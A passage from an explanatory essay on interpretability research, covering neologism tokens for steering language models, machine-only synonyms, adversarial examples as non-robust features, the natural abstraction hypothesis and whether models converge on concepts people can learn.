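For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 percent of that gap, bringing the average down to about 2 sentences. The table gives the scores for all seven simple concepts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the long explanations by summarizing Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word.

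| Concept | New word | Long explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long explanations often worked almost as well as the new words, but an inaccurate explanation can also score well if it produces the measured property in a different way. The explanation for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or string of characters. It scored 127 percent because the test measured only how wrong the answers were.

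The explanations may also depend less on Gemma's understanding of the new word than they seem to. The questions contained the word, so Gemma's replies could show the behavior as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", and that Gemini may have noticed how often Gemma used "like" in its replies and included that in the summary. Such a clue would still help someone studying an unexplained feature, but it would come from an observer rather than the model's own account.

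The method also worked on more specific concepts from AxBench, a set of tests for steering methods. New words for five concepts, such as islands or payments, had overall scores between 1.54 and 1.91 on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompts that stated the concept in English scored between 1.72 and 1.92, so here too ordinary language would have been enough.

The study's closest example of a machine concept was the "likely" answer, one to which Gemini gave a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the prompt used a new word for them, and 28 percent of the time when it contained five examples instead. Gemma was not just writing shorter answers, since only 4 percent were short when the team asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers. A phrase can define this concept, but most people could not tell by reading an answer whether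 Gemini would give it a higher probability, and the new word did not teach them to.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the training on another open model, Mistral 7B, with two new words. A word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5 percent of the gap, compared with 94.8 percent for plain instructions. A word for answers suited to young children closed 69.2 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for plain instructions. A new word may therefore have little advantage over a description when people can already describe the concept.

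When asked to explain the new token for child-friendly answers, Mistral sometimes invented words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone". Park and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to write the new token and failed because no answer in its training had contained it, so the invented words may not be names for concepts that people lack.

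### Words that are synonyms only for the model

In an early experiment with single-sentence answers, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and its list included "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to a single sentence. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because their meanings seem unrelated to a human reader, but they affect the model in a similar way.

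"Lack" may even describe the new word better than "single sentence". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the research, reports that a request for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu got a list of ingredients and the instruction "Repeat". A direct request for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. The researchers set out to teach the model sentence length, but it may have learned a style they had not described.

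But people have no trouble understanding terse answers. It is surprising that the word "lack" triggers them, but this is a fact about how the model responds to a word. It resembles a false friend between two languages, a familiar-looking word with a different meaning that speakers of both can easily grasp. The word also affects Gemini, so the association is not unique to Gemma, but Google makes both models and they may have learned from similar data.

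Some of the other synonyms probably reflect the words the embeddings started from, traces of which may have remained after training. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise", "identical" and "accurate" itself. These closed between 27 and 57 percent of the gap, but asking for exactness can shorten an answer anyway, because precise answers tend to leave out padding. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which closed no more than 2 percent.

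A better test would start the same word from several different embeddings and keep only the synonyms that recur. It would also compare them with unrelated words in the same prompt, to see how often any odd request shortens an answer. There is some evidence that not every odd request does, because "record", another of the synonyms for single-sentence answers, had no effect.

Researchers could adapt the method to a feature that no description fits. They would train a new word on answers the model gives when steered with the feature, using its normal answers as the contrast. They could then ask the model what the word means and check whether its explanation reproduces the effect of steering. Training another word on answers steered in a random direction would show how plausible the model's explanation is when there is nothing to explain.

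A shortcut skips the training and treats the feature's own vector as if it were a word. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* describes inserting an SAE feature's vector into a prompt where a token would normally go, then asking the model for a definition. A natural language autoencoder produces its text in a similar way, and with either method the model may write something fluent but wrong.

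With either method, an explanation made of machine-only synonyms would help researchers control the model without helping them understand the feature. The new word would only label the feature, much as its number in an SAE does. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* also says that the conditions under which models can explain such words are unknown, and asks whether the ability weakens for concepts less closely tied to particular words. Concepts without names could well be of that kind.

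### Borrowing concepts from a model

If some features track useful concepts that people have not named, people could add those concepts to their languages. In an online discussion titled *Could LLMs help generate new concepts in human language*, one participant describes browsing GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Many seemed coherent, but the participant could not find a word for them in any language they spoke. They wondered whether English could import such concepts, as it has imported words from other languages.

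The post describes asking ChatGPT to invent a useful new concept. One suggestion was "thought ecology", the balance among a person's thoughts, beliefs, attitudes and feelings. The post calls the suggestions interesting but not very novel, and notes that their names just joined existing words. A model's features might be a better source, because a model can use a distinction that it would never produce when asked for a new idea.

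The participant's impression is only a starting point. Such a feature would still need the usual checks on its description and recurrence. If the feature passes them, the lack of a word for it in a few languages suggests at most that it is unnamed. Because a reader found it coherent, a phrase might convey it.

People could learn a word for "taking back something already said or done" in a minute, but whether they kept using it would depend on how often they needed to talk about newspaper corrections and unpicked knitting as the same kind of thing. A feature can help a model predict text even if people would rarely need a word for it.

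## Prediction statistics or undiscovered natural categories

Bills and colleagues left open whether a model's unnamed concepts would be by-products of predicting text or natural categories that people have not yet discovered. A running total of weak cues that a comma comes next would be an example of the first, and "isotope" in 1900 is an example of the second. Four kinds of evidence could help distinguish them.

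| Evidence | By-product of prediction | Natural category | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | Recurs mainly in models trained in a similar way | Recurs in models of different kinds | Models often share training data |
| Other data | Disappears or changes its meaning | Persists wherever the category occurs | The new data may not contain the category |
| Other tasks | Helps with little except the original prediction | Helps with tasks that depend on the same part of the world | Two tasks may share a quirk |
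| Guiding people | People learn at most to predict the model | People find something new and confirm it without the model | People see patterns in almost anything |

Recurrence in other models is the easiest of these to check, but it is weak evidence for a natural category, because two models that learn the same task from similar data will also pick up the same by-products. A dispute that began in 2019 about image classifiers shows how this happens.

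### Patterns that predict labels and mean nothing to people

A change too small for anyone to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as a plane. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples and had tended to treat them as aberrations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images contain faint patterns that predict the label well but make no sense to people. Classifiers learn these patterns because training rewards only accuracy.

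For a task with two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where x is an image and E is the average over many images. The feature is also robust if the average stays above zero after the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose a feature for a dog's outline averages 0.8, and the worst small change to the image lowers this to 0.7. The feature is robust because its average stays positive. A feature for a faint texture might average 0.6 but fall to −0.4. On ordinary photographs the texture predicts the label nearly as well as the outline does, but a small change can make it predict the wrong label.

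To test whether non-robust patterns are enough to classify images, the team used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly until a standard classifier put it in that class, and relabeled it to match. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The team then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They repeated the experiment with part of ImageNet, a larger collection.

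| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed target for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get about 10 percent right on CIFAR-10. The 43.7 percent for fixed targets is the most surprising result, because the visible content of those training images was misleading. If every dog in the training set were labeled "horse", a classifier that learned from outlines would call every unaltered dog a horse and get none of them right. The classifier must therefore have learned patterns that people do not notice.

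Independently trained networks can also share these patterns, which mean nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool one classifier. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by that classifier's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model that relies on such patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

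### Real properties or artifacts

Other researchers soon questioned how much of this reflected real properties of images. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that altering an image can add a little of the target class's visible content, which might explain some of the accuracy with random targets. The experiment with fixed targets controls for this, because relying on the visible content there would have led to the wrong answer.

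Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no generally useful pattern. Nakkiran searched for alterations that would fool one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled the intended classifier 98.6 percent of the time and a newly trained one 0.8 percent of the time. Standard alterations fooled a newly trained classifier 52.1 percent of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the training experiment with fixed targets. Training on images with the standard alterations gave 23.7 percent accuracy on unaltered images, and training on images with the new ones gave 2.5 percent.

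Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They also pointed out that the alterations that did not transfer to other networks were the ones that taught a new network nothing. Finding that a pattern fools only one network is therefore more informative than finding that it fools many, because the first kind is probably an accident of that network, while the second could still be a by-product of how all the networks learned.

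Changing the training method is a better test of that. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on images that contained only robust patterns or only non-robust ones. They trained some networks with labels and others without, using three methods: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They fitted a simple classifier to each network's activations and compared its accuracy with the result for a network trained the same way on ordinary images.

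On CIFAR-10, the robust patterns kept at least 79 percent of the normal accuracy under every method, while the non-robust patterns kept only 31 percent under the worst method. On another dataset, the non-robust patterns kept 65 percent when the network learned from labels and 14 percent when it learned by removing noise. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They had extracted the patterns from classifiers trained with labels, which may have favored patterns suited to that method. Still, one would expect a by-product to behave this way, and a feature that only helps a language model predict the next token would be similar.

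Some of the patterns may look meaningless only because of how people see them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes artifacts of a dataset from small patterns that look like noise alone but are entangled with visible ones. A few pixels of fur, for example, might mean nothing to someone who could not see the animal. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed how a computer would label adversarial images and scored well above chance on most of them. It also suggests that people may miss the patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough or they cannot take in fine detail spread across a whole image. If so, people cannot perceive the pattern but may still have the concept.

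More recent work connects the patterns with superposition, the overlap between feature directions in a network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. Changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed how robust they were. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition in both toy models and a real image classifier.

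*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers an explanation that draws on both accounts. Elimadi trained a toy network to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood for non-robust patterns. After training on adversarial examples, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four conditions. With ordinary training, it dropped none in two of those conditions. The result may not apply to real networks, because Elimadi made the strong features 30 times larger than the weak ones and trained the network to copy its input rather than classify it.

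If superposition causes most adversarial examples in real networks, some of the patterns that seem meaningless may be interference between ordinary features rather than features themselves.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The idea of an undiscovered natural category assumes that the world contains categories for a model to find. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), the hypothesis is that systems in our universe have useful summaries much smaller than the systems themselves, and that many different minds and machines learn to use the same ones. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair moves, because the effects of the hairs are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. A machine with quite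 different goals would need much the same summary.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give two conditions under which one observer's concept is guaranteed to be available to another. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what both observers see, and let Λ be a hidden quantity that one of them uses to explain the two parts. Λ is a natural latent if it meets both conditions, at least approximately:

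P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

The equation means that for someone who knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other. H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part, and ε is small, so the inequalities mean that either part alone is almost enough to work out Λ. Temperature is a natural latent. Two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and beyond that, the motion of the molecules in one region gives no information about the other.

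For example, suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of five. If they know which kind it is, seeing one batch doesn't help them predict the other. Either batch is also enough to identify the kind almost every time, since a guess based on the majority of its five flips is right 99.1 percent of the time. One batch reduces the uncertainty about the kind from 1 bit to about 0.04 bits on average. The kind of coin is therefore very nearly a natural latent. The number of heads in the first batch is not, because it can't be worked out from the second batch.

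Suppose another observer makes the same predictions about the flips but thinks in terms of each coin's serial number. That observer can work out the coin's kind, because the serial number identifies the coin. Wentworth and Lorell prove more generally that if Λ is a natural latent, an observer can work it out from any hidden quantity that makes the two parts independent. They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The other observer might use X₁ or X₂ itself as the hidden quantity, so a guaranteed concept must be recoverable from each part alone.

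Researchers could test whether an unexplained feature in a language model tracks something stable in the text by cutting passages in half and checking whether either half alone reveals how active the feature is in the whole passage. A feature for French text would pass, while a running total of forty weak cues would probably fail, because each half would contain only some of the cues. A feature that passes could still be tracking something as trivial as one website's formatting.

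### What the theory leaves open

Chan, Lang and Jenner published the main critique of the hypothesis two years before this theorem. They objected that existing results often concerned infinite limits and that some had only rough proofs. The 2025 theorem partly addresses this, since it applies to as few as two parts and allows for approximation, but their other objections still apply.

One problem is that natural abstractions depend on how an observer divides up the world. Suppose two particles are always either both near +1 or both near −1. Each particle's position reveals the sign of the other's, so the sign looks like a natural latent. But physicists can describe the same particles just as well by their average position and the distance between them. Only the average depends on the sign, so the average and the distance share no information. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by assuming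 that their two observers already agree on what the parts are.

Another objection is that information theory ignores how hard it is to extract the information. Chan and colleagues give the example of a cryptographic function that scrambles a message without losing any information, although nobody can recover the original in practice. Similarly, a theorem might guarantee that a model's concept is a function of human concepts even though no person could ever compute that function.

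Chan and colleagues also note that no theorem shows that minds or machines will actually learn natural abstractions, or that these abstractions form a limited set of distinct categories. For example, a system could track a rotating gear's speed, its temperature or any weighted mixture of the two. Wentworth largely accepted that these claims lacked theoretical support. Chan and colleagues add that the hypothesis is ultimately empirical and had not had a major test when they wrote.

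More important for undiscovered categories, the theorem also assumes that both observers make the same predictions about what they see. People who lack a category will often predict less well than a model that has it. A chemist in 1900 who expected all atoms of an element to weigh the same would have made different predictions from a model that tracked isotopes, so the theorem would not have guaranteed a translation.

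Observers can also differ in what they can sense. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems that are identical except that one has a color camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the system with the color camera learned the concept "blue", few people would count this as evidence against the hypothesis, because the cameras explain the difference. But the hypothesis becomes hard to refute if its defenders can explain every mismatch this way. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, so it might find regularities that people never get the chance to notice.

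### Olah's conjecture about more capable models

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, proposed that models become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder once they pass it. Hubinger described this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) and warned that the post was an interpretation of Olah's views. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. With more capacity, their concepts become crisper. Past roughly human performance, Olah expects the concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien". "Alien" seems to be used loosely here, since the post does not claim that people could never learn such concepts.

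The evidence for the rise was that a stronger image classifier, InceptionV1, was more interpretable than a weaker one, AlexNet. The fall was speculation, and Hubinger suspected that it would happen only when people worked without AI assistance, and that with assistance interpretability might level off or keep rising. A strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts little or no fall, because the concepts most useful to a more capable system would still mostly be the ones that people use.

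Bills and colleagues found low description scores in larger models, but this does not refute the first half of the conjecture, because they described single neurons, many of which mix several concepts. To test the second half, researchers need systems that outperform people, such as strong chess networks. Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts were harder to read from the deeper layers of one such network. But they compared layers within that network, while the conjecture is about networks of increasing ability.

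### How much models converge

If the world favors certain categories, models trained separately should represent things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models grow, their representations become more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when some models learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

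*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Some measures compare how all the items in a sample are arranged in two models. For a fixed sample, these scores rise as the models' activations have more dimensions, even if the activations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

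To correct for this, the team shuffled one model's items many times, so that they no longer matched the other model's, and recomputed the score each time. They then found a threshold τ that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score and 1 is the highest possible score. If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.25, the calibrated score is only about 0.07. When the original score was the best match across layers, they took the best match in each shuffled comparison too.

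They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Before calibration, a standard measure of overall arrangement had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. A local measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both models. Unrelated models would share about 1 percent of neighbors. This measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration.

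The models agreed on which items were neighbors but not on how far apart they were. For example, two models might both place a harbor next to a pier and a lighthouse, but one might put the lighthouse twice as far away as the other does. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of very strong agreement, while the original evidence for it comes from neighbor overlap, which is one of the weaker forms.

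Shared neighborhoods could still help researchers search for undiscovered categories. If image models and text models both grouped certain items together and people could not see why, the group would be worth studying. A match between an image model and a text model is better evidence of a natural category than a match between two language models, which may have been trained on the same web pages. But people chose what to photograph and how to describe it, so even this match could reflect human habits.

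### Comparisons with human concepts

Language models also organize familiar concepts much as people do. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. They then compared how 67 models arranged the concepts. Models that got more than 70 percent of the words right had similar arrangements, while those below 50 percent differed from the better models and from each other.

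In Llama 3 70B, one of the best of these models, the similarity between two concepts correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar they were. An older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers reached 0.46. Xu and colleagues also used the model's activations to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

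Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, studied single neurons in Pythia models. For each concept, they found the neurons whose activations best separated sentences about it from other sentences, then measured how much these sets of neurons overlapped for 1,000 pairs of concepts. The overlap correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.70 in a model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 in one with 1 billion and 0.79 in one with 12 billion. Agreement between people was 0.84, so the largest models were already close to the highest correlation one could expect.

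These results make it likely that language models and people divide up everyday things in similar ways. They fit the rising part of Olah's conjecture, though the gain from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters was tiny. But both teams started from words that people already had, so a model could match every human rating and still have thousands of concepts that none of those words describe.

### Why shared concepts may not be understandable

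Agreement between models doesn't show whether people can understand what the models agree on. Pierucci and colleagues treat these as separate questions, since two models could converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description. The image classifiers come close to a real example, because their non-robust patterns carried over from one network to another and predicted labels well, yet people looking at the images saw only noise.

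Models can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with natural categories. They often share training data, network designs and a training task, and any of these could lead them to the same by-product. Conversely, people can easily understand some features that appear in only one SAE.

People may lack the data or the senses to notice a real category that two models share. They might still learn the concept if someone showed them the right contrast, as they can learn about ultraviolet light from instruments. The models' convergence would be evidence that the concept is worth teaching, but not that people will learn it.

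### What a discovery from a scientific model would need to show

The most convincing sign of an undiscovered category would be a finding that experts could confirm without relying on the model. Hubinger describes Olah's idea of using AI as a microscope. Researchers would train a model to predict data, then learn about the world by studying what the model had learned. For example, they would use a translation system to learn about languages rather than to translate.

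Models of proteins, genomes and medical scans are well suited to the search for undiscovered natural categories, because researchers can check a feature against laboratory measurements or patients' later health. But a feature can lead to a new fact without revealing a new category. Suppose a feature in a protein model fires on 40 proteins, and a database lists 37 of them as binding zinc. Laboratory tests then show that the other three bind zinc too. This result is useful, but biochemists already had the concept of zinc binding. The feature seemed to differ from that concept only because the database was incomplete.

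The case would be different if the 40 proteins had no recorded property in common, and biologists then found that all of them changed shape in acid in a way nobody had described. People can find a shared trait in almost any group, as the annotators in the BERT study did for random directions. The biologists should therefore write down the proposed property, then test new proteins for it without knowing which ones activate the feature. If the shape change occurs in 17 of 20 proteins that activate the feature, but in only 2 of 20 similar proteins that don't, the category exists independently of the model.

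A predictive feature in a medical model could also be a by-product of how hospitals collected the data. It might predict a disease because it responds to marks left by the scanner at the hospital that treats the sickest patients. Experts could confirm that the marks are real and predict the disease in the original data. But the feature would fail on scans from other hospitals, so testing it there would expose the problem.

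The AlphaZero study met only part of this standard, because its puzzles tested whether the grandmasters could match AlphaZero's own moves. A stricter test would check whether players who had studied the concepts later won more games against other people.
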